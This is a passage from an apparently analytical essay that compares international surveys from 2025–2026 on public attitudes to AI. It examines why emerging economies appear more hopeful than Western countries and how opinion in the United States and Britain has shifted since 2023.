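АПН names five places where more people were mainly excited than mainly concerned: Israel (29% excited), Ghana (27%), Nigeria (25%), South Korea (21%) and Bangladesh (10%). If only 10% of Bangladeshis were mainly excited and even fewer were mainly concerned, more than 80% must have felt both equally or given no answer. Many of them may not have had an opinion. In India in 2025, 26% chose none of the three answers, compared with 2% in the United States.

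South Korea also shows that a single fear doesn't reliably indicate a country's overall mood about AI. Three-quarters of South Koreans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, the same share as in Australia, but Australians are among the most concerned people in Pew's survey and South Koreans are among the least. In 2025, 61% of South Koreans were equally concerned and excited, the highest share in any of the 25 countries.

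### Gallup's 37 countries

On 22 September 2026, five days after Pew, Gallup published early results from the AI questions it had added to its World Poll in partnership with Microsoft. These results also came from 37 countries, though not the same ones as Pew's, and Gallup drew nearly the opposite conclusion. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports that optimism outweighs concern.

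*Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that more adults expressed positive feelings about AI than negative ones in 34 of the 37 countries. The three exceptions were the United States, Egypt and Palestine, according to *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026). Pablo Diego-Rosell, a senior scientist at Gallup, told Gault that people who already live with a lot of stress may react more negatively to AI, which seems plausible for Palestinians in 2026. He added that Gallup's data can't separate feelings about AI from people's wider circumstances.

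The count of 34 countries makes the public look more hopeful than the answers about AI's effects do. Majorities in 25 countries expected AI to improve their daily lives, but majorities in only 18, just under half of the total, expected it to be good for their country. The drop fits Gallup's interviews, in which some people wanted to distinguish between AI's effects on themselves and on others. It also suggests that Public First would have found more optimism if its best-known question on AI's effects had been about people's own lives instead of society.

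Gallup asks its questions on attitudes only of people who have heard of AI, so these majorities also exclude everyone who hasn't. In the median country, 81% had heard of AI tools. If 55% of those people expect AI to improve their lives, they make up about 45% of all adults. For hopeful people to be a majority of adults there, about 62% of those who have heard of AI would have to be hopeful. The effect is largest in countries where few people have heard of AI, which are mostly poor.

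Diego-Rosell told Gault that the Netherlands, Canada, the United Kingdom, New Zealand, Ireland and Malta all rank near the top for worry, and that worrying about AI "appears to be a uniquely Western phenomenon". Gallup calls this the "Paradox of the Worried West" because people in these countries also use AI a lot. "Uniquely" is too strong, since Egypt and Palestine are two of Gallup's three exceptions and Brazilians are as concerned as Americans in Pew's survey. Diego-Rosell had also not yet seen results from France or Germany.

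The evidence is better for a smaller group, the rich English-speaking countries. Ipsos describes six of them, Britain, the United States, Canada, Ireland, Australia and New Zealand, as more anxious. Five of the six are also worried or negative in Gallup's results, and the sixth, Australia, has the highest level of concern in Pew's. Public First's two most pessimistic countries also belong to this group. The four pollsters used different questions and methods, so they are unlikely to have all made the same mistake.

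### The same countries in several surveys

Pew's 2025 survey has figures for 13 of Public First's 15 countries, all except Singapore and Vietnam. The table starts with the country that had the highest net score in Pew's survey (the share of people more excited minus the share more concerned). Public First's ranks run from 1 (most hopeful) to 15, and are correct only if GZERO Media lists the countries in that order.

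| Country | Public First 2026, place | Pew 2025: more concerned (%) | Equally both (%) | More excited (%) | Net score | Other results from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 3 | 19 | 39 | 16 | −3 | |
| Nigeria | 1 | 24 | 36 | 20 | −4 | Pew: 25% more excited, fewer more concerned |
| South Africa | 5 to 10 | 30 | 42 | 18 | −12 | |
| Germany | 11 | 29 | 53 | 17 | −12 | |
| Japan | 5 to 10 | 28 | 55 | 16 | −12 | |
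| Indonesia | 5 to 10 | 32 | 49 | 14 | −18 | |
| France | 13 | 35 | 49 | 15 | −20 | |
| Poland | 5 to 10 | 37 | 42 | 15 | −22 | |
| Mexico | 5 to 10 | 35 | 47 | 13 | −22 | |
| United Kingdom | 12 | 39 | 46 | 13 | −26 | Ipsos: 29% excited, 62% nervous |
| Canada | 14 or 15 | 45 | 45 | 9 | −36 | Pew: 50% more concerned |
| Brazil | 4 | 48 | 37 | 10 | −38 | Pew: 52% more concerned |
| United States | 14 or 15 | 50 | 38 | 10 | −40 | Pew: 52% more concerned; Gallup: negative feelings lead |

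Eight of these countries have a known or nearly known place in Public First's ranking. All but Brazil come in almost the same order in both surveys. Nigeria and India swap places, as do France and Britain, but Pew found only small differences within each pair. This agreement is reassuring because Pew interviewed Indians and Nigerians in person, whereas Public First almost certainly reached them online.

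The two surveys disagree on Brazil, which is the fourth most hopeful country in Public First's survey and one of the most concerned in Pew's. Opinion can't have changed between the surveys, since Pew's 2026 interviews ended in the month Public First published its results. Public First's online sample may explain part of the difference, as Poushter and colleagues found that people who are online almost constantly are more likely to be mainly excited about AI. But a far larger share of people have internet access in Brazil than in India or Nigeria, so an online sample should represent Brazilians better, yet the surveys agree on the other two countries. The questions are therefore a more likely cause. Brazilians may expect AI to be good for society, through better healthcare for instance, and still feel uneasy about having more of it in their daily lives.

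### Whether Asia and Latin America are more hopeful

Ipsos sums up its 2026 results by region. People in Asia and Latin America are on average more likely to be excited about AI products and to see more benefits than drawbacks, while people in Europe and North America are more likely to be nervous. Country averages of Pew's results from 2025 support only half of this summary:

| Region | Countries | More concerned (%) | More excited (%) | Net score |
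|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 4 | 24 | 17 | −7 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 3 | 28 | 18 | −10 |
| Europe | 10 | 37 | 16 | −22 |
| Latin America | 3 | 41 | 12 | −29 |
| United States and Canada | 2 | 48 | 10 | −38 |

Asians were less concerned than Europeans, as Ipsos' summary would suggest, but Latin Americans were more concerned and less excited than Europeans. This was not due to Brazil alone. Argentina's net score of −26 was the same as Britain's, Mexico's −22 was the same as Poland's, and none of the three Latin American countries scored above the European average.

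Both pollsters can be right about Latin America if people there are both very excited and very worried. A Mexican who is very excited but even more worried would count as excited in Ipsos' survey and as more concerned than excited in Pew's. Ipsos' online samples could also make the region look more hopeful than Pew's face-to-face interviews do.

Asia is more hopeful on average, but not everywhere. In Pew's survey, South Korea (+6) and India (−3) were well above every European country. Japan had the same net score as Germany (−12) and almost identical answers otherwise, with more than half of people in both countries equally concerned and excited. Japan was also in the middle of Public First's ranking, although above Germany. Indonesia's net score in Pew's survey was lower still, at −18, the same as the Netherlands.

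European countries also differ a great deal. Their net scores ranged from −9 in Sweden to −38 in Italy, a spread of 29 points, while the averages for Europe and Asia were 15 points apart. Region alone is therefore a poor guide to a country's attitudes. Sweden was more hopeful than Indonesia, and Italy was about as worried as Brazil. Ipsos writes that whether people are positive or sceptical about AI "depends on where you live", which is a fair description of the differences between countries.

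### Why one poll finds optimism and another concern

Part of the disagreement between Gallup and Pew comes from how they treat people with mixed feelings. Suppose that out of 100 people, 25 are only excited, 15 are only worried, 50 are both and 10 are neither. A pollster who asks about each feeling separately will find 75 excited and 65 worried, and can report that more people are excited than worried.

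Now suppose another pollster asks the same 100 people which feeling is stronger. Of the 50 with mixed feelings, 25 say both are equal, 20 say they are more worried and 5 say they are more excited. The totals are now 35 more worried and 30 more excited, so worry leads even though nobody has changed their mind. The result reverses whenever worry's lead among people with mixed feelings is larger than excitement's lead among everyone else. Here those leads are 15 people and 10 people.

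This probably happens in some real countries, though nobody seems to have asked the same people both kinds of question across many countries. It is most likely where hope and worry are close to balanced. In the United States, worry outweighs hope whichever form the question takes, though the form affects by how much. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five recent surveys and found more negative views than positive in all of them. When Pew and Gallup offered Americans a middle answer, only 9% chose the positive one.

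Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* reports that 9% of Americans are mainly excited about AI, while 31% of Americans in Public First's survey thought AI would make society better. If both samples are sound, at least a fifth of Americans expect AI to improve society without being mainly excited about it.

Asking which feeling is stronger can also give a misleading picture of young people. Poushter and colleagues found that older adults in 18 of 25 countries were more likely than younger ones to be mainly concerned about AI. In Israel, 46% of adults under 35 were mainly excited, compared with 15% of those aged 50 and over. These answers don't show that young people worry less, because someone who is very worried about AI and even more excited about it counts as mainly excited.

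The results also depend on which feelings a survey asks about. Gallup asks people to answer yes or no to several, including happy, sad and worried, and then compares positive feelings with negative ones. Few people are sad about AI, even if they worry about it, so including sadness can lower the negative average. Suppose that 60% of people in a country are worried about AI, 10% are sad about it and 40% are happy about it. The two negative feelings average 35%, which is less than the 40% who are happy, even though most people are worried. Something like this may have happened in Britain. Diego-Rosell's remarks imply that it is one of the 37 countries where positive feelings outnumbered negative ones, although Ipsos found more than twice as many Britons nervous as excited.

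However, answer options don't explain everything. In an Ipsos survey for Google, 33% of Americans and 69% of both Indians and Mexicans were more excited about the possibilities of AI than concerned about the risks. The American figure could be consistent with Pew's if Google's survey had no middle answer. About two-thirds of the 37% of Americans who felt both equally in Pew's survey would then have had to choose excitement, which is high but possible.

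The same explanation can't account for the whole difference in Mexico. Pew found 13% of Mexicans more excited than concerned in 2025 and 47% equally excited and concerned. Even if everyone in the middle group had chosen excitement, the total would be 60%, or 65% with the 5% who gave no answer. At least some of the difference must come from the wording, the timing or the people questioned. The word "possibilities" prompts people to think of what AI could do for them, while Pew's phrase about the increased use of AI in daily life may remind them of something they didn't ask for.

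## Why people in emerging economies are more hopeful

GZERO Media writes that people in emerging economies often expect AI to drive economic growth and create opportunities. Other explanations include trust in government, young populations, a lack of office jobs for AI to replace, and a general faith in technology. No large survey seems to have asked people why they are hopeful. The usual test is whether countries with more of the supposed cause are more hopeful, and whether the explanation fits exceptions such as Singapore, which is rich but hopeful.

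The table collects national figures that help with this test. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, includes an Ipsos question on whether people trust their government to regulate AI responsibly. Laughlin's *The AI Trust Report* (2026) gives net trust in ChatGPT, as measured by the American polling company Morning Consult. GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* (May 2026) reports how many people in Generation Z, now in their teens and twenties, call the dangers of AI "very serious".

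| Country | Trust own government to regulate AI (%) | Net trust in ChatGPT | Gen Z who call AI's dangers very serious (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | not reported | +80.4 | 28 |
| India | 65 | +72.5 | 40 |
| Vietnam | not reported | +59.6 | 19 |
| Brazil | 48 | +55.5 | 23 |
| Indonesia | 76 | +54.8 | 39 |
| South Africa | 55 | +50.2 | 39 |
| Mexico | 67 | +47.8 | 33 |
| **Emerging economies, average** | **62** | **+60.1** | **32** |
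| Germany | 49 | +21.8 | 24 |
| Poland | 61 | +21.3 | 31 |
| Japan | 32 | +21.0 | 12 |
| France | 42 | +19.9 | 18 |
| United States | 31 | +18.0 | 40 |
| United Kingdom | 39 | +11.2 | 30 |
| Canada | 40 | +3.0 | 27 |
| Singapore | 81 | not reported | 30 |
| **Advanced economies, average** | **47** | **+16.6** | **27** |

### Growth and access to services

AI may have more to offer where services are scarce. A chatbot that explains algebra is a convenience for a pupil with a good teacher, but it could be the best teaching available to a pupil in a class of 80. Melbourne Business School suggests a similar explanation for the results of its 47-country study with the accounting firm KPMG. Half of the people in emerging economies thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 38% in advanced economies. People in emerging economies were also more likely to say they had already benefited.

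Young people in poorer countries expect better services. Anna Barford, Anthony Mugeere and Giulia Occhini surveyed young adults in ten African and South Asian countries (allAfrica, 2026). Nearly 80% of the 1,864 participants expected AI to improve their education, according to the version of their article on the South African site Stuff. But the survey included no Western countries, so it can't show that young Europeans expect less.

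Americans also expect AI to improve some services. Laughlin reports that their expectations for the next five years were positive on balance for healthcare (+14) and education (+5), but negative for the economy (−5), democracy and elections (−16) and privacy (−24). Much of their pessimism therefore seems to come from fears about areas such as privacy and democracy, rather than from a belief that AI can't help patients or pupils.

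The evidence on economic growth is weaker. People who expect AI to make their country richer might also expect it to create jobs, but even in Nigeria only slightly more people told Pew they expected job gains than job losses. Singapore, which already has excellent schools and hospitals, doesn't fit well either. Stanford HAI reports that more than 80% of people there expect AI to change their lives profoundly within three to five years, and that more are excited than nervous about AI.

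### Office jobs

*More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds* (Southern, 2026) reports that people in high-income countries more often expect job losses, perhaps because more of them work in offices.

It is less clear that fears about jobs determine how people feel about AI overall, since South Koreans are very pessimistic about jobs but have little general concern about AI. Their answers about jobs also depend on the question. In a 2025 survey that Stanford HAI cites, more than 60% of South Koreans expected AI to create more jobs than it eliminated, yet 76% told Pew in 2026 that it would lead to fewer jobs. More than 60% of people in Japan also expected a net gain in the 2025 survey, although Japan has a lot of office work. The lack of office work in emerging economies probably explains some of the difference in fears about jobs, but not much of the difference in hope.

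### Trust in government

People may welcome a new technology more readily if they trust their government to control it. In the 13 countries with data, trust averages 62% in emerging economies and 47% in advanced ones. The United States had the lowest trust of all the countries Ipsos surveyed. Singapore had the highest, which would help explain why Singaporeans are hopeful even though their country is rich.

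Other countries fit this pattern less well. Only 32% of Japanese people trust their government on AI, but Japan has the same net score as Germany in Pew's survey of concern and excitement. Poles trust their government far more than Germans do, yet they are more worried about AI. Across the 12 countries with both figures, the correlation between trust in government and Pew's net score is 0.43, which could easily arise by chance with so few countries.

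The correlation between trust in government and trust in ChatGPT is much stronger, at 0.71. But both questions are about trust, so people who readily say they trust things would raise both figures. Seeing little danger in AI could also lead people to trust the government to handle it, rather than the reverse. The wording of the question also affects the answers. Stanford HAI notes that 44% of Americans told Pew they trusted their government to regulate AI effectively, 13 points more than in the Ipsos survey.

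A related explanation is the level of democracy. In *Democracy and AI Acceptance* (2025), the economists Kiss and Rosa-García compared national results from the Melbourne study with the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index, which scores countries from 0 to 10. People in more democratic countries accepted and trusted AI less. Accounting for democracy reduced the lead of emerging economies by 35 to 40%. The economists suggest that people who live with opaque decisions may get used to them, or that deference to authority may extend to AI.

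The pattern also held with democracy scores from 2017, before the AI boom, and with China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt left out. Adding measures of wealth, age, education and AI literacy to the analysis made the lead of emerging economies small or statistically insignificant.

This does not show that these factors explain the difference. Emerging economies are defined largely by national income, so adjusting for income removes much of the difference that needs explaining. AI literacy is partly self-rated, and people who like AI probably use it more and feel more skilled. Kiss and Rosa-García warn that data from 47 countries at a single point in time can show correlation but not causation.

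### Age and use at work

Emerging economies have younger populations, and young people in most countries trust AI more than old people do. If this explained the gap, people of the same age in both groups of countries should feel much the same. Laughlin gives net trust in ChatGPT by age, which makes it possible to check:

| Age | Emerging economies | Advanced economies | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 29 | +58.8 | +20.2 | 38.6 |
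| 30 to 44 | +62.5 | +24.0 | 38.5 |
| 45 to 64 | +61.2 | +17.2 | 44.0 |
| 65 and over | +46.3 | +6.5 | 39.8 |
| All adults | +60.1 | +16.6 | 43.5 |

These are country averages without Singapore, and the row for people aged 65 and over also leaves out Vietnam. Age explains very little of the gap in trust, which is nearly as wide within each age group as among all adults. If about a quarter of adults in the emerging economies were 65 or over, as in some rich countries, their average would fall by only about three points.

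People in emerging economies may be more hopeful about AI because they use it more at work, and those who save time with it have a good reason to like it. In the Melbourne study, more than 80% of employees in India and Nigeria regularly used AI at work, compared with about half in most of Europe and North America.

But those figures come from an online survey, and measures of the whole population show the opposite pattern. Stanford HAI reports that AI adoption rises with national income per person, and the 2025 Pew Research Center survey found the same for awareness of AI. So the heavy use reported in emerging economies probably reflects who answers online surveys more than how much the average worker uses AI.

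People who use AI more don't always trust it more. In Japan, use and trust rose together, according to Laughlin. In the United States, the share of adults who use chatbots rose from 31% in May 2024 to 49% in April 2026, but by May 2026 more than a third of Americans said they did not trust AI at all.

### Belief in science and technology

People who believe that science and technology do good tend to think well of AI too. *Conditional Values* (2026) found that this belief predicted views on AI better, and more consistently across countries, than anything else it tested. The link was weaker in a few settings and may have been negative in one.

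The study uses a statistic called AUC to measure how well a model predicts attitudes to AI. AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who favours AI than to a randomly chosen person who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Leaving out the question about science, the best single predictor, lowered the AUC by only about 0.02, which suggests that attitudes to AI depend on many things.

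Rice and Wu (2025), in *Difference in and Influences on Public Opinion About Artificial Intelligence*, examined support for science, trust in institutions and other influences in 20 economies. *Conditional Values* cites their article as earlier evidence of the same link. But even if a belief helps explain why some Nigerians are more hopeful than others, it can explain the gap between Nigeria and Canada only if Nigerians hold it more strongly on average. That seems quite likely, but checking it would require asking the same question in both countries.

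### Fear in hopeful countries

People in emerging economies seem to be hopeful about AI despite also fearing it. GlobeScan surveyed 31,960 people online in 33 markets in July and August 2025 and asked how serious they considered several global problems. In both India and the United States, 40% of Gen Z respondents called the dangers of AI very serious, the highest share in any market. Among the countries that Public First also surveyed, the average share was slightly higher in emerging economies (32%) than in advanced ones (27%).

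The national figures for Gen Z are rough. Each market had about 970 respondents, and if a quarter of them belonged to Gen Z, the margin of error would be about six points. Still, young Indians and young Americans seem about equally alarmed by AI, while young Indians trust ChatGPT much more. Among people aged 18 to 29, net trust is +70.5 in India and +12.9 in the United States. An explanation has to account for why young Indians expect more good from AI, since they don't seem to see less danger in it.

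The Philippines is an even clearer case. Bautista and colleagues analysed the International Social Survey Programme's 2024 questions for NORC, an American research organisation. They found more concern there than in any of the other 28 countries on all three of their measures: worry about jobs, discomfort with riding in a driverless car and discomfort with robotic surgery. On average across the countries, 57% were uncomfortable with driverless cars and about half with robotic surgery.

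Yet net trust in ChatGPT is +44.3 in the Philippines, about twice the level in Germany. People can trust a chatbot and still refuse to let a robot operate on them. People in Japan and South Korea were consistently more comfortable than most with both driverless cars and robotic surgery, so wealth doesn't always bring unease.

### How a large gap can explain little of the variation

Even large national gaps are compatible with Bautista and colleagues' finding that differences between countries account for only about 5 to 7% of the variation in attitudes. That share compares how far apart countries are with how far apart individual people are. For a yes-or-no question and two equally large groups of people, a simple version is

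share between groups = (gap ÷ 2)² ÷ (p × (1 − p))

where p is the overall share who say yes. Suppose that 50% of people in one group of countries are worried and 70% in the other. Overall, 60% are worried, so the share is 0.1² ÷ (0.6 × 0.4), or about 4%. A 20-point gap would make headlines, but it would account for only 4% of the variation, because each group contains many people who are worried and many who aren't. The NORC study uses a different formula, but the same reasoning applies.

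The low percentage is therefore weak evidence about the gap between emerging and advanced economies, especially as most of the 29 countries are rich.

This percentage is also easy to confuse with those in studies of national averages, which cover only the differences between countries. The full model in Kiss and Rosa-García's article accounts for 92% of the differences between countries in acceptance of AI. If those differences make up 6% of all variation between people, the model accounts for only about 5.5% of that variation.

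### Who answers online surveys

Part of the gap probably exists because online panels in emerging economies include too many young, educated and well-connected people. Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025) reports that less educated people were more concerned about AI in Pew's 2025 survey, so including too few of them makes a country look more hopeful.

Stanford HAI notes that the Nigerian respondents in the Melbourne study were more urban and better educated than Nigerians overall. The study reports that the differences between countries remain after controlling for age and education. That helps, but a graduate in Lagos who answers surveys for small rewards may still be keener on technology than other graduates of the same age.

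Pew's face-to-face interviews in six of Public First's emerging economies provide a better check. In these samples, people in emerging economies were only a little less worried about AI than people in advanced economies, and hardly more excited. In 2025, an average of 31% in the six countries were more concerned than excited, compared with 38% in the seven advanced economies with data. The shares who were more excited were 15% and 14%, so the gap in net scores was only eight points. The samples can't be the whole reason why this gap is so much smaller than the one in trust in ChatGPT, because Pew also asked a very different question.

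### Habits of agreeing

Some people tend to agree with whatever statement a survey gives them, which researchers call acquiescence. *Response Styles in Cross-national Survey Research* (Anne-Wil Harzing, 2006) compared how people answer surveys in 26 countries and found large national differences, with more agreement in collectivist and hierarchical societies. If people in emerging economies agree more readily, they will seem more hopeful when the statement is hopeful.

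The effect is easy to estimate. If a share *a* of people agree with everything and a share *t* of the others really hold the view, the survey will show

observed share = a + (1 − a) × t

In the Melbourne study, 39% of people in advanced economies and 57% in emerging ones trusted AI. If real trust were 39% in both, and only people in emerging economies had the habit of agreeing with everything, about 30% of them would need to have it to produce the whole 18-point gap, which is hard to believe. If 10% had it, the observed share would be 45%, and the habit would account for six points, or a third of the gap.

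Biased samples could account for more of the gap. If panels in emerging economies missed 40% of adults, and trust among those people was 20 points lower, the survey would overstate trust by eight points. Together with the six points from acquiescence, that would explain 14 of the 18 points. These inputs are guesses, and adding the two effects probably exaggerates the total, because the less educated people who tend to agree most readily are also the people online panels most often miss. The two effects together could plausibly explain between a third and three-quarters of the gap in online surveys of this kind.

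Some results are hard to explain by a habit of agreeing with survey questions. People with that habit should say both that AI excites them and that it makes them nervous. Indonesia had some of the highest excitement in Ipsos' 2025 survey, but fewer than half of Indonesians were nervous. The Philippine results are also hard to explain by this habit. High numbers meant comfort on the questions about cars and surgery, so people who always chose high numbers would have seemed comfortable with both.

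A preference for strong answers could better explain the results in India, where people are hopeful about AI and also very likely to call its dangers serious. But many Indians may simply expect AI to do a great deal of both good and harm.

### Which explanations hold up

Better access to services is the most convincing of the real causes. It fits what young people in Africa and South Asia expect from AI, and it explains how they can be hopeful while recognizing its dangers. A stronger belief in technology probably also contributes, although the evidence comes mainly from differences between individuals. Trust in government may matter a good deal in Singapore and Indonesia, but it predicts attitudes poorly in Japan, Poland and Brazil. Youth explains almost none of the hope, and the shortage of office jobs mostly explains fears about jobs.

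None of these studies tests causes. They compare existing countries or people, and emerging economies differ from advanced ones in too many ways for a comparison of 15 or even 47 countries to separate the effects of those differences. Researchers could run an experiment, such as giving AI tutors to randomly chosen schools in Nigeria and Germany, then checking whether parents' views of AI changed more in Nigeria. Testing for acquiescence would cost much less, since a pollster would only need to show half of each national sample the statement "AI will make society better" and the other half "AI will make society worse".

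## How opinion has moved since 2023

GZERO Media's headline describes AI as "becoming" a top global concern, but none of the press accounts mentions an earlier survey that asked the same question in these 15 countries. A single survey can't show that concern has risen. The share who named AI could have been a tenth in 2024, or a third then too.

Public First has repeated other questions in the United States and Britain, and those can show change. Unrepresentative online panels also distort these changes less than they distort a single year's results. If a panel always has too many people who are keen on technology, each year's result is too hopeful by about the same amount, and subtracting one year's result from another removes most of the error.

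### Public First's American results

In its 2024 poll, Public First asked Britons whether AI would make things better, make them worse or have no impact. The table gives Americans' answers, as Dahlkamp reports them, to a similar question that Public First asks every year.

| Americans' expectations of AI | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better for society (%) | 39 | 40 | 31 |
| Worse for society (%) | 34 | 36 | 40 |
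| Net score, society | +5 | +4 | −9 |
| Net score, own life | +15 | not reported | +5 |
| Net score, next generation | +10 | not reported | −4 |

Nearly all of the fall in the score for society happened in a single year. The score fell by one point between 2024 and 2025, then by 13 the next year. If about 1,200 Americans answered each time, the margin of error on the 13-point drop is roughly ±7 points, or ±9 with a design effect like the one in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey. Americans almost certainly became more pessimistic, but the true drop could be as small as four points.

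The share who expected AI to make society better fell by nine points, while the share who expected it to make society worse rose by four. The remaining share, who expected no effect or didn't know, grew from 24% to 29%, so some former optimists may have become unsure about AI without turning against it.

The fall in the score for people's own lives is less certain, because two sources give different starting points. Dahlkamp gives +15 for 2024, but the Center for Data Innovation published results that May of 32% better and 22% worse, or +10. Public First ran several polls that year, so the two figures may come from different ones. The margin of error is six or seven points, so a fall from +15 to +5 would be outside it, but a fall from +10 to +5 could be chance.

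The Next Web writes that Americans' net sentiment fell from "a strongly positive score" to "barely positive" in two years. This must refer to the score for people's own lives, since the other two are now negative.

The series shouldn't be extended back to 2023, because Public First asked a different question that year. In March 2023, it asked Americans how they felt about AI, and 39% felt positive and 20% negative, a net score of +19. The 2024 score of +5 is 14 points lower, but the two aren't comparable, since many people who feel positive about a technology don't expect it to improve society.

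In Pew's surveys, most of the rise in concern about AI had happened by 2025. According to ThePrint, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited rose from 37% in 2021 to 50% in 2025 and 52% in 2026. Only two points of that 15-point rise came in the year when Public First's score for society fell by 13. The share who were mainly excited fell from 10% to 9%.

The two results are compatible, because Pew's question can't measure much further loss of hope. Only a tenth of Americans were mainly excited in 2025, so a nine-point fall would nearly eliminate that group. Someone who stopped expecting AI to improve society may have told Pew in both years that they were equally concerned and excited.

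### Britain

Britain has the better evidence for the period since 2023, because several organisations have each asked the same question more than once. The Office for National Statistics asks people whether they agree that AI will benefit them. In November 2023, 38% agreed and 14% disagreed. By June 2026, 36% agreed and 27% disagreed, so net agreement fell from +24 to +9.

The share of optimists barely fell, unlike in the American results. The new pessimists seem to have come mostly from people with no firm view, since the share who neither agreed nor disagreed fell from 47% to 37%. This is consistent with people forming an opinion of a technology they had hardly thought about in 2023.

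Disagreement also rose faster after August 2025, by seven points in ten months compared with six in the previous 21. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) found a turning point at a similar time, with trust in the AI industry peaking in October 2025 and then softening, even though people reported using AI more. Public First's American score fell some time between its 2025 and 2026 surveys, which is consistent with both findings.

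King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* reports a smaller shift. Deltapoll surveyed 2,055 adults in June 2026, and 52% thought AI had more risks than benefits, up from 48% in October 2023. If the earlier sample was about as large, the margin of error on this change is about ±3 points before accounting for weighting, so the rise is only just distinguishable from chance. In the 2026 survey, 42% deliberately limited their use of AI, mostly because of privacy and security, and some of them felt positive about AI.

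| British results | 2023 (%) | 2026 (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office for National Statistics: disagree that AI will benefit them | 14 | 27 | +13 |
| Office for National Statistics: agree that AI will benefit them | 38 | 36 | −2 |
| Ipsos: AI products have more benefits than drawbacks | 46 | 38 | −8 |
| King's College London: AI has more risks than benefits | 48 | 52 | +4 |

All four results moved in the same direction, but by very different amounts. Excitement changed fastest. Ipsos found that the share of Britons excited by AI products fell eight points between 2025 and 2026, while the share who saw more benefits than drawbacks took three years to fall by the same amount.

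The decline may have started before 2024. Public First's poll that year found Britons "around a fifth more likely" to choose negative emotions about AI than in 2023. That is a relative increase, such as from 20% to 24%, so the change was small. ITIF, an American think tank, still titled its press release about the same poll *Brits More Optimistic Than Not About AI, But Worried About Jobs* (2024).

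### Other countries

Whether opinion has soured worldwide is much less clear. Stanford HAI, using Ipsos data, reports that the share of people who saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025. Ipsos found that the share fell in 2026 in 17 of the 28 countries it had also surveyed the year before.

These results don't form one series, because the first two are averages across all the countries Ipsos surveyed in each year and the third is a count of countries. The set of countries also changes. The 2026 survey covered 32, so at least four of them had no figure for 2025. If four new countries were 20 points more hopeful than the other 28, they would raise the average by 2.5 points, more than half the rise from 2024 to 2025, without anyone changing their mind.

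The count of 17 is also weak evidence of a general decline. If opinion had not changed anywhere, and each country's result were equally likely to rise or fall by chance, the probability that at least 17 of the 28 would fall is about one in six. It is somewhat lower if some results did not change. And if 2025 was an unusually good year for AI, some of these countries may only have returned to where they were in 2024.

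In Pew's comparison, Lippert and her colleagues are also cautious, reporting growing awareness of AI but growing concern only "in some places". Between 2025 and 2026, the share of people who were mainly concerned rose by five points in Canada and four in Brazil, while the share who were mainly excited rose by five in Nigeria. These changes are close to the margin of error, but they don't suggest that opinion is shifting in the same direction in every country.

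Public First seems to have found the same contrast, because Dahlkamp calls the belief that AI will be good for society "persistent" in Singapore and India. If opinion is stable there and falling in the United States and Britain, the gap between hopeful and worried countries has widened since 2024. The press reports give no earlier scores for Singapore or India, so the increase can't be calculated.

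### American polls of autumn 2026

American opinion had apparently not recovered by the autumn. An Associated Press and NORC poll published on 8 October found that 64% of American adults, including majorities of both Republicans and Democrats, thought AI was developing too fast. Only 8% thought it was developing too slowly.

This result makes Public First's reported majorities for a pause more believable, at least in the United States. Still, some of the 64% may prefer slower progress to a pause. The question also didn't mention China, and mentioning it might have lowered the figure.

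Roser's November comparison of five surveys for Our World in Data makes it unlikely that American pessimism comes only from one pollster's wording. It doesn't show when the pessimism began, because it compares different questions instead of following one question over several years.

### Young adults

Dahlkamp writes that the American decline was most pronounced among people aged 18 to 24, but the figures barely support this. Young people's net score for society fell by 17 points, from +4 to −13, while the score for all adults fell by 13, also from +4. The four-point difference is much smaller than the margin of error on the young people's change, which is about ±21 points.

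Dahlkamp adds that young people in Britain "mirrored" these results. The Next Web reports that "net positivity" among British 18-to-24-year-olds fell from 62% in 2023 to 46% in 2026, but these figures almost certainly come from a different question than the American series on whether AI will make things better or worse. The British figures start a year earlier, and they show young people still very positive, whereas young Americans are now negative on balance.

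The 62% and 46% may not be net scores in the usual sense, the positive share minus the negative share. For a net score of +62, at least 62% of young Britons would have to be positive even if nobody were negative, and 81% would have to be positive if everyone took a side. In the same year, American adults had a net score of +19 on how they felt about AI. Pollsters also use "net" for the sum of two answers, such as "very positive" and "fairly positive", and 62% would be an ordinary total for young people. If the figures are sums of this kind, the positive share fell by 16 points. With 130 young respondents in each year, the margin on that fall would be about ±12 points, so it is probably real. If they are true net scores, the margin is about ±17 points, and the fall could be due to chance.

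Pew Research Center has stronger evidence that young people have changed their views more than others. Its *Young adults are now just as likely as those 30 to 64* shows that in 2024, 61% of Americans under 30 expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, compared with 66% of those aged 30 to 49. By June 2026, the figure for under-30s had risen 12 points to 73%. Even if each survey included only 400 under-30s, the margin of error on that rise would be about ±6.5 points. The figure for all adults rose seven points, so if under-30s are a fifth of adults, the figure for everyone else rose about six. Young people's expectations therefore worsened about twice as much, although they started out more hopeful and have mostly caught up with older adults.

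ThePrint reports that 48% of Americans under 30 told Pew in June that AI would have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, the highest share of any age group, while 14% expected a positive effect. Pew Research Center's *Young adults’ worry over AI continues to climb* shows that the share of young adults who are mainly concerned about AI has risen and the share who are mainly excited has fallen.

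### The market for first jobs and other explanations

The most common explanation for the change among young people is that they fear AI will take entry-level jobs. Dahlkamp mentions their anxiety about the labour market and the dire predictions about it from heads of AI companies. Pew's results fit this explanation well, because jobs are the subject on which young Americans' expectations have changed more than everyone else's. Britons' agreement with Amodei's prediction about entry-level office work suggests that they are worried about these jobs too.

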